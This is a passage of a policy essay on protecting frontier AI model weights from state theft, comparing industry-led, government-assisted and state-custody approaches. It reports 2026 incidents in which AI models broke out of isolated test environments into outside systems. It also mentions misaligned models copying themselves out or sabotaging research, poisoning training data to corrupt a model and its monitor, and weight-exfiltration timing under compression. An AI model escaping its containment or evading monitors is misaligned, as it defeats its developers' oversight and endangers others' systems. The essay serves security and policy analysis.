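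Current products do not meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a protected part of the host's processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial security designs do not address physical attacks. Existing chips also cannot stop a hostile host from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. A company could instead use only larger bundles of operations that it has checked beforehand, which would be more work but would not need the chipmaker's cooperation.

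### Two people for every sensitive step

Any sensitive operation on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, needs approval from two authorised people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Splitting a cryptographic key between the two can prevent either from acting alone. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure rooms, and all other visitors need an escort. Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person rule partly on the grounds that private vetting might miss a sophisticated spy.

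If 20 people can give approval and a foreign service has a 1 per cent chance of having recruited each of them, the chance that it has recruited at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, and the chance that it has recruited at least two is about 1.7 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the draft.) The rule would therefore cut the risk by a factor of about ten if each recruitment were independent of the others. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because the first recruit can tell the service which colleagues are in debt or unhappy, or can trick one of them into approving a request. The rule makes weak vetting less dangerous, but it still needs vetting that works fairly well.

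### Suppliers and outside data

For hardware, the draft mostly applies existing NIST guidance on supply chains. A company keeps a list of its suppliers ranked by how critical they are, checks them continuously and requires them to impose the same terms on their subcontractors. It inspects critical components before first use, for example by X-ray, and tests a sample of its accelerators to see whether they block access by the host and reject unsigned code. The draft also calls for several suppliers of critical parts where the market offers them. Where it doesn't, companies have to compensate for the dependence in other ways, which the draft doesn't specify.

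Thiergart and colleagues also treat training data and other outside text as supplies to be secured, because attackers could plant examples in them. New data stays in a physically separate area until automatic screening has cleared it, and people review what the screening flags. They concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. No company can solve this problem at present by spending more, and they do not suggest that a government has the answer either, so it needs research.

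### Rooms for classified work as the model

The buildings follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. Everything connected to the protected network has to be inside a space built to these rules, called a "Red Zone". Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell. There are no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away.

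Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals and disturbs its power supply, and a skilled attacker can recover information from either. Red Zones therefore have radio shielding and their own power conditioning. The racks that hold the weights get a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, reducing their power by a factor of ten billion. The draft leaves open whether the racks need that much shielding. A lower requirement would make them cheaper, but the draft does not estimate the saving.

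### What a limit on outgoing data can do

The narrow link out of each enclave is the most unusual part of the design. Its hardware limits how many bits can pass through per second, and software cannot override that limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model-generated text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that over the network. Companies therefore do not have to predict the attacker's method, which is valuable against an intelligence service with unpublished techniques.

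The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, come to 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy them out in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. Legitimate work needs far less capacity. An English word takes up roughly 48 bits without compression, so even the slower connection could carry about 20,000 words a second.

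The 93 days matter because they give defenders time to notice the theft. If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of spotting it on any given day, a thief who needs 93 days goes undetected about 39 per cent of the time (0.99⁹³ ≈ 0.39). A 2.2-hour transfer would almost certainly succeed. The limit is therefore much more useful with good monitoring than without it.

Compression weakens the limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink its weights by a factor of 16 to 100. They started from weights of two bytes each, so for the one-byte model the factor is about 8 to 50, which cuts the 93 days to 12 at the low end and less than two at the high end. With 12 days and the same 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the thief succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. Their main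 test used a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, and they did not show that a frontier model could be fully recovered after compression at the highest factors. But they also found signs that larger models may be easier to compress, so a cautious company should plan for the upper end.

The company can respond by lowering the limit. At 20 kilobits a second, a model compressed fiftyfold would again take about 93 days to steal. But the link could then carry only about 400 words a second, which might be enough for a small team of researchers, though hardly for thousands of AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a setup in which the strongest model answers short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full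 text.

A limit also has to apply to all outgoing links combined, since ten links at 1 megabit a second each would let the uncompressed weights out in about nine days. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, because they take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Guards, searches and escorts have to prevent that, and their job is harder because, under the draft, encrypted disks would routinely move between enclaves. The limit also does not protect ideas, since 10 kilobytes of code would pass through the 1-megabit link in less than a tenth of a second.

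The draft leaves companies to set the limit according to the size of their models. Anthropic already restricts how much data can leave its systems, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). That paper also recommends letting a message out only in reply to one that came in, so that a thief inside the data centre could not start a transfer alone.

### What has to start early

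Companies can change an access rule within days, but other parts of the design take years. Shielding has to be in a building's plans, and chip security features have to be in the chip's design before it goes to the factory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a developer that wants such features must approach chipmakers while they are still designing the architecture. Companies also need time to build up the staff and procedures for vetting. A developer that builds an ordinary data centre now may need another one for SL5 in 2028.

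The best argument for starting without the government is that a company would pay only to keep SL5 possible, as in Nevo's plan.

The schedule may still be too slow. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosted the group, warns that on the current path automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. A standard that companies can use in 2028 or 2029 could come after automated AI research has begun, which is the moment it is mainly meant for.

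The Task Force is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page recruiting for the project on the website of MATS, a research-training programme. The work includes measuring how productive researchers are on an isolated network. The page is the group's own account and gives no results yet. A mock site could show whether people can work under these rules, but it would not provide the required accelerators, which do not exist.

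### Where the draft leaves room for the state

Thiergart and colleagues point to government in four places. In each of them they also describe what a company could do alone.

| Task | What a company can do alone | What government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | A disclosure form like the government's, checks of lawful private sources, interviews | Classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers |
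| Encrypting lines between sites | Two commercial devices that meet a high federal standard | Devices that the NSA certifies for classified material |
| Obtaining genuine chips | Lists of approved bidders and manufacturers | Access to the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme |
| Approving secure buildings | Certification by the company's own security officer | Official accreditation |

The guidance for only three of the 43 controls mentions help from government, and the approval of buildings is a separate open question. This is weaker support for the industry-led view than the count suggests, because some controls matter more than others. Two-person approval, escorts and unsupervised access all depend on good vetting, so weak vetting would affect much of the design. The encryption devices matter less. According to the guidance, the NSA's version only "may be preferable", and a developer that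 works as a government contractor may be able to get it.

The list is also much shorter than Nevo's, and includes no test attacks by the NSA or intelligence reports on foreign services. This is partly because it is a first draft that covers only measures with long preparation times, and partly because it is meant to describe what a company should build, whereas Nevo asked what the country needs.

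The two sides already work together on standards. NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data-centre security in July, where Thiergart presented the SL5 draft and a colleague presented a version of the ICD 705 rules for AI data centres. RAND spoke about a standard for SL3, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation spoke about its own framework. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks. Inclusion in the programme does not imply endorsement, but NIST could eventually turn some of this work into an official standard that buyers or regulators could refer to.

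Experts from several sectors want both engineering and help from the state. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which work mattered most. Hardware that protects models in use came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and companies could develop both. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, and joint investment by government and companies sixth. The paper says state threats are more than any single company can handle. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose this interest. Irregular's technology chief also contributed to the SL5 draft, so the two documents are not fully independent.

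### What the companies did in 2026

If industry can do most of this work, leading developers should already be doing some of it without a government order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after the company's Mythos model had made it a more attractive target. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their goals by early summer.

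Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it. Internal services have to prove their identity to each other, and fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain weights. The reduction in access is especially important because the company's 2025 security standard did not require proof that its controls would stop employees with such access. None of these measures appears to have required a government's help, but they are still well short of SL5. Blocking traffic by default leaves a physical connection in place, and someone could allow traffic that should have stayed blocked.

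OpenAI acted later and under more pressure. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored more limited access, then reviewed each type of work separately. Model-written code now has to run in more strongly isolated environments. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests it took the changes seriously.

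*OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an attacker who compromises a single task or support service can no longer reach the internet through it alone. OpenAI is thus claiming at least two layers of defence there, but the article describes the details as vague. OpenAI also aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity by its models. That would be fast enough to stop a theft of weights over a 1-megabit link, because only a tiny part of the model could have left by then. Over a 1-gigabit link, however, the one-byte model in the example above could be gone in about 17 minutes if someone had compressed it to an eighth of its size.

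OpenAI had another reason to go further in September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its Astra model could, with suitable tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards while such a model is being developed. In August, the company had already held back a significant number of Astra research tasks until they met a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

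OpenAI also uses its models for defence: they check new code, look for attack routes through its systems and handle almost all security alerts first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said that a model had found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes. A personal website is much simpler than a data centre, but if such tools work on larger systems, they would make the engineering cheaper for companies. Brockman added that "No company can do this alone" and asked AI companies, security firms and software maintainers, but not governments, to share what they find.

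The main evidence against the industry-led view is that in 2026 models reached real systems from several test environments that developers or their outside evaluators had meant to isolate. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It pointed out that its incidents took place at an outside evaluator and did not result from its internal security. OpenAI's incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. By November the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools.

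These failures do not show that the SL5 design would fail. The environments were software partitions on machines that still had some route to the internet, which the draft removes. The companies also fixed many of the problems themselves within weeks. But a network stays isolated only if everyone who repairs, updates or extends it follows the rules, and the companies had been wrong about much simpler setups.

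They were also slow to notice. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Under the SL5 draft, a Red Zone would be certified as meeting the requirements by the company's own security officer, who could easily make the same kind of mistake. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government's approval.

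## The view that government must take charge

Under both views described so far, the company chooses its security level, asks the state for help if it wants any, and can change its mind, as Anthropic did when it dropped its own requirement for security against states. Other people think this is too weak to protect something a foreign military would badly want. Some would impose security by law, and some would put the most capable models in state-controlled facilities.

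Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case early, in his June 2024 essay "Lock Down the Labs", part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) deserved the same protection as the blueprints of a bomber or a nuclear submarine, and that companies were guarding them like ordinary office software. He predicted that US companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without a publicly confirmed theft on this scale, but one could have happened without becoming public.

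Aschenbrenner thought companies could probably withstand the commercial espionage of 2024 if they copied good practice from elsewhere. Quantitative trading firms, for example, keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He expected government to become indispensable once China made AI its top intelligence priority. An unnamed security expert had told him that China could then probably still steal the weights even after a crash programme by the companies, and that getting the probability below 10 per cent would take more or less a government project. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, though it is consistent with RAND's caution about SL5.

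### Why help on request may be too weak

A company that accepts slower research for the sake of security loses ground to its competitors. A security rule for every company would slow all domestic rivals equally. Aschenbrenner thought the country would gain from such a rule even if it slowed research by 10 per cent, because keeping 90 per cent of the speed of American progress as an advantage over China is better than keeping none.

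This comparison assumes that theft is certain without the measures and impossible with them. Suppose US developers are 12 months ahead, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and the measures slow them by about 1.2 months over a year. The measures are worth it if they reduce that year's chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 12). They might easily do so against a determined foreign service that currently faces weak defences, but they would not if the service could get in anyway or if an exempt company leaked the same secrets.

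Another reason not to wait for companies to ask is that security takes a long time to build. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (War on the Rocks, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Aschenbrenner argued that if the country starts late, it will have to choose between continuing with a model that China can steal and pausing until the defences are ready. He also expected the government to demand a crackdown eventually, which would disrupt research much more than tightening security gradually. These arguments support starting early, which a subsidy or the voluntary work on SL5 could also achieve. They support compulsion only if companies would otherwise start too late.

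The public also bears most of the damage when a company underestimates a foreign intelligence service, while a company that overestimates one has spent billions on security it didn't need as its rivals bought chips. A government can treat such excess spending as insurance, as it does with weapons it never uses. Arnold therefore wants the state to share the cost of security as a "strategic co-investment" in the leading companies.

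Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, made a similar argument in December 2026. She told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more", The Free Press Journal reported. If companies could already do more, part of the problem is a lack of will, which a law can address. A law would help less where companies lack the ability, and Brianna Rosen, quoted in the same report, asked the government for classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

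### A legal duty or state custody

A legal duty lets the company keep its model, buildings and staff, while the state sets a standard, inspects and punishes violations. State custody means the model is held in a state-controlled facility, where officials decide who may enter and what the model may do. Neuberger's remark supports a legal duty but does not address custody.

Arnold mostly wants binding rules for companies, in three tiers based on a model's risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. For medium-risk models, companies would have to publish information and run safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. High-risk models would require government-audited data centres, staff with federal clearances, and a classification system that makes the models and the methods for building them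 state secrets. He thinks a full "Manhattan Project-like program" may not be necessary.

Arnold was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory transparency about safety tests and plans. He objected that publishing a security plan doesn't stop a spy. He is less convincing on how bad the companies' security is, because he relies heavily on Gladstone AI's study, whose most alarming claims outsiders can't check. His top tier is also closer to custody than it first appears. If the methods for building a model are state secrets, officials can decide who works on it and what the company may publish, no matter who owns the data centre.

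Many proposals tie a developer's duties to a model's public release. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory government reviews before release and for denying federal contracts to companies that fail, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The reviews would examine whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, not how well the company guards it. President Trump's June 2026 executive order also concerns access before release and explicitly does not create a permitting requirement, according to National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would escape such rules, even though a thief might want that model most.

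*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay, describes several kinds of internal company models that could be especially dangerous. Companies keep versions without safeguards for testing, train some models to misbehave in order to study the behaviour, and tune others for hacking or biology. Some may never be fully evaluated because nobody intends to release them. The essay proposes that any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public one should have security that can defeat at least OC4 attackers. It asks companies to commit to this voluntarily because its author had seen no sign that the government would require it.

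In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a way to make such a standard binding. The rules would apply when a company trains a model using more than a set amount of computation, whether or not it ever releases the model. 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned training run and describe their security. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to begin. The security rules would become stricter as models improved. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate the advanced chips it needs.

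Belfield's proposed rules would cover the large models that a company trains only for its own use. They would also have to cover every version derived from a model above the threshold, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation compared with training it. Belfield acknowledges that his approach would make much less sense if better algorithms sharply reduced the computation needed for a dangerous model.

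The accelerators that the SL5 draft calls for do not exist yet, so a law requiring SL5 now would in effect ban the training of any model it covered. Legislators could accept that pause, or they could set a standard that companies can meet but that leaves a gap in defenses against the strongest attackers. Some people want government custody because of this gap.

The last of Belfield's four proposed institutions would have the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at a few heavily secured sites. The partners would agree on a pilot project, increase investment if it worked, and then add the remaining projects. Fewer sites would be easier to guard, but they would also be more valuable targets, because a single recruited insider or act of sabotage could affect the whole allied effort.

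### Whether the state keeps secrets better

The case for government custody assumes that the government protects secrets better than companies do. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but thinks only it has the necessary powers and experience, including intensive vetting, the threat of prison for leaks, and the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Such records can contain details of debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a foreign intelligence service can use to choose whom to approach. If the government vetted AI researchers in the same way, it would have to protect a similar file on each of them.

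In 2016, a CIA employee copied many of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017. An internal CIA task force estimated that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 34 times the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. The task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that there were no effective controls on removable media. Although this was a secret unit, it lacked precautions that RAND expects of companies at security levels well below SL5. The task force also admitted that if the employee had secretly given the data to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

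A more recent claim is much less certain. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. The claim is secondhand, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that no government agency has publicly confirmed it.

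An unnamed US official gave a weaker version in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that, in a test with intelligence agencies, Mythos identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours but was not necessarily able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later warned against taking the quote literally and thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, so he had a reason to choose a dramatic example.

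Even the official's version suggests that classified networks have flaws a capable attacker could find quickly. It doesn't show that companies would do better, since their networks might have failed the same test. The agencies also found these flaws by looking for them, as a good defender should.

Supporters of state control reply that governments have often kept their most important secrets for years. Aschenbrenner gives an example from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. The following year, a German physicist made a faulty measurement that his colleagues could not check against Fermi's. According to Aschenbrenner, this led the German project to choose heavy water, a decision that ultimately doomed it. The story is good evidence for secrecy but does little to support state custody, because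 the pressure on Fermi to keep quiet came from another physicist, Leo Szilard.

The later wartime programmes are better examples. The United States kept the design of the atomic bomb from Germany and Japan, and Britain hid the fact that it had broken the German Enigma cipher from Germany throughout the war and from the public until the 1970s. The Soviet Union learned both secrets through agents inside the programmes. Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the bomb's design, and John Cairncross passed on decrypted German messages. Still, a few years of secrecy from the main enemy was extremely valuable in that war, and it might be enough for AI too. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, but one or two months would not.

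The public record probably makes governments look worse than they are, because failures become public while successes stay secret. It supports confidence in a few exceptionally well-guarded programmes, but not in government networks generally. The agencies may also be short of people. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, June 2026). Warner is an opposition politician, but former officials raised a related concern in July, telling the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). That makes stronger security more urgent, but also makes it harder to believe that the same agencies are ready to take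 charge of it.

The case for a legal duty depends much less on this record than the case for custody does, because inspectors need to recognise bad security, not run a better data centre themselves.

### Who would control the models

Whoever guards the only copies of a very capable model can also decide how to use it. State custody would therefore give a few officials control over a technology they could use for surveillance, war and holding on to power. Secrecy would make abuse harder to notice, because outside researchers, journalists and most legislators could not see what happened at the site.

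Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows why state custody of AI models worries people. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). Anthropic could refuse because it controlled its models. If the government had held them, the officials who wanted those uses might already have had access.

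In June 2026 the government also ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Straight Arrow reported that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The government did not hold the models' weights, but Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Allied governments and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access without warning, although allies kept the older Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK.

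Aschenbrenner mainly answers that the alternative is worse, because authoritarian states will end up with the models that companies fail to protect. This may justify taking a risk with the US government, but it doesn't limit what that government could do. Belfield addresses the problem more directly, arguing that a partnership between several governments and companies could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. In principle, each partner could object if another tried to use the model for its own ends.

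The June order suggests that such a partnership would need firm rules. If the United States could exclude its allies overnight, they would have little power to restrain it. They would need something the United States could not withdraw alone, such as a vote on how the partners use the model, or part of the key that unlocks the weights. But partners can only check on each other if each has its own people close to the model, and every government added this way gives foreign intelligence services more people to recruit.

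## The view that state-proof security is out of reach or too costly

People who favour company efforts, state help or state control all think strong security is worth building. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons, which call for different policies. Someone who thinks SL5 will come too late should want companies to delay their most dangerous models. Someone who thinks it would slow research too much should look for measures that slow it less, or want every developer to accept the same slowdown. And if rivals will soon catch up without stealing anything, the money might do more good protecting the hospitals and power companies that someone could attack with a dangerous model.

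### Whether SL5 can come in time

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and have it running six months later, which means between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates held, the most valuable models would exist for roughly one and a half to three and a half years before anyone could guard them at SL5. The gap would be much shorter if OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 is more accurate.

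*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing their critical software if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, but it sets no date for this. It also projects that by early 2027 AI agents might complete software tasks that take human experts a full working week. That falls far short of running a research programme, so the projection doesn't imply that SL5 will be needed in 2027. But capability forecasts could be wrong in either direction, and shielded buildings and new chips take years to produce either way.

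AI could also speed up the security work. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a fictional scenario about the next few years, grades the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. In the scenario, the leading company reaches the top level for both by December 2027, with AI systems doing much of the work. Such a speedup is easiest to believe for software. But SL5 requires programs to come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, so engineers would have to replace many popular tools. The replacements would not yet have had the testing by thousands of users that has already exposed flaws in the popular tools.

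Some sceptics, including a few of the experts RAND interviewed, think SL5 would fail even if it existed today. They can point to the theft of F-35 fighter designs, which Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, described in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The aircraft's intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, and the US government had strong reasons to protect it. Chinese attackers still stole many of the designs by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to get into others. The comparison is closer for chips and data-centre equipment, which pass through many suppliers, than for model weights, which an AI developer can keep in far fewer places.

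A second worry is that even a perfect defence against theft would leave developers open to sabotage through the outside data that training requires. An attacker might use that data to corrupt both the model and a second model that monitors it for bad behaviour.

The timing argument is a good reason to expect a dangerous period when valuable models are weakly protected. It only weakly supports giving up on SL5, though, because the models of 2029 will probably be more worth stealing than those of 2027. Early work also keeps SL5 achievable later and costs much less than running at SL5 now.

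### What isolation would do to research

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a model gave a deceptive answer. In an ordinary office she can load the model, record its internal activity, download a tool from the internet and ask someone on another team for help. Under SL5 she has no internet connection and must wait for tests, a signature on her code and a second person's approval of any sensitive step. Her recordings may have to stay inside the enclave because they contain too much information about the weights. If the company also divides its staff into compartments, she may never learn that a colleague has already solved the problem. Each obstacle might delay her by only an hour or a day, but research involves many quick rounds of trial and error, and the delays would recur in every round.

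Some safety researchers expect strict security to hurt their own field most. Much of the work that looks useful in the next few years needs wide access to the strongest model, because researchers retrain it, try to get past its safeguards and study its internal workings. People who want to make models more capable can try many of their ideas on small models first, which need less protection.

If this is right, the harm depends on how much more security slows safety work than capability work. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's next model needs 12 months of each, and that security slows capability work by 10 per cent and safety work by 30 per cent. The model would be ready after about 13.3 months, with only 78 per cent of the planned safety work done. The company could release it then, less well tested than it would have been without the security measures, or wait until about month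 17 for the safety work to finish.

There are good reasons to doubt that the difference would be so large. Capability researchers need the strongest model too, since training it means working with the weights directly. A company could also give safety teams priority for approvals and space inside the enclaves, although each additional person is someone else a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Safety teams would also want many of the same restrictions if they needed to contain a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, which might sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines. According to Thiergart and colleagues, defences against such a model overlap substantially with those against states.

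Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either slowdown. Aschenbrenner assumed 10 per cent for the sake of argument. Ladish's guess was about spending: he thought SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate. OpenAI did not quantify the delays caused by its 2026 restrictions, which were well short of SL5. Anthropic's isolated prototype and the Task Force's mock data centres may provide figures, but neither project has published any.

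A trial could settle much of this dispute. A company would randomly assign similar research projects to two groups of teams, one working on its ordinary systems and the other on an isolated network with SL5 rules. It would compare how long the projects took and how good the results were, separately for capability and safety work. The trial would have to last several months, because people work slowly while learning new procedures. It should also include AI agents, since they may run most of the experiments by 2028, and waiting a day for a human signature could delay their work much more than a person's.

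Testing the rules one at a time would also help. If two-person approval caused most of the delay and the lack of internet access caused very little, a company could adopt the isolated network at once and look for a faster way to approve requests. Companies could publish the percentages without telling an attacker anything useful about their defences.

### How much a thief would gain

The other sceptical argument is that security protects a lead that won't last. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate put the gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

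Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This method favors the open models, because a model that is probably a little worse can count as caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

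Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first point. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Part of the larger lag might be due to faulty set-ups at the outside companies that run open models for private tests, which can lower the scores. Some individual tests also show longer lags than Epoch AI's average. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

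More recent estimates differ on the trend. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that Chinese models, many of which are open, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter US rules on renting advanced chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation.

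These figures suggest that a state can have something like a released frontier model three to ten months later without stealing anything. This weakens the case for expensive security around models that are already on sale. It also changes the earlier calculation about a security rule that uses up 1.2 months of research a year. If the lead is nine months instead of 12, the rule would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by about 13 percentage points instead of 10 to be worthwhile. If the lead is four months, it would have to cut that chance by 30 points. However, the calculation includes only the value of the lead and leaves out what the thief might do with the model.

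The lag is much less informative about models that a company hasn't released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief could take one of those. If a company used a model internally for three months before release, and open models matched it four months after release, someone who stole it on the first day of internal use would gain seven months. A company close to automating its own research, which is the case SL5 is meant for, might keep its best model private for much longer.

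The value of a month's lead varies, too. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, a rival that stayed four months behind would be about twice as far behind in ability. A rival can also be close behind on average but far behind in the skill that matters most. Tom's Hardware reports that recent Chinese models have fallen short of expectations, especially in cybersecurity. A few months' exclusive use of a model far better at finding unknown flaws could be very valuable to an intelligence service.

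Measures that slow rivals down make theft more attractive. Restrictions on chips and distillation make it harder to develop a frontier model quickly by legitimate means, but someone who steals the weights doesn't have to train the model and needs only enough chips to run it. The United States therefore has more reason to protect weights if its other measures work.

A thief also gets a stolen model at once and without working safeguards. The speed is the more important difference from an open model, because people can remove an open model's safeguards too. Ladish's group did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The missing safeguards matter more when the alternative is paying for access to a closed model.

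### What partial security can do

Even security that a determined state could defeat makes theft more expensive. Ladish thinks advanced state services can compromise almost any target but have to choose their targets carefully, because a new zero-day can cost millions of dollars and each use may lead someone to discover and fix it. RAND similarly classes states' standard operations as OC4 and reserves OC5 for a handful of their top priorities. To steal from a developer at SL4, a state would usually have to make the theft one of those priorities, in place of another target.

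The harm from a theft also depends on who the thief is. A foreign government that stole a dangerous model would have reasons to keep it from terrorists and rival states. It might share the copy with allies or fail to protect it, but theft by a state is still better than a criminal group selling the weights or publishing them online. Security that keeps out everyone except a few states therefore prevents many of the worst outcomes. It will need regular improvement, though, because, as Nevo warns, AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

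Partial security is less adequate for a model that could automate AI research, because one theft by a capable rival may be enough to cause the harm, even if that rival protects its copy well.

### Planning on the assumption of theft
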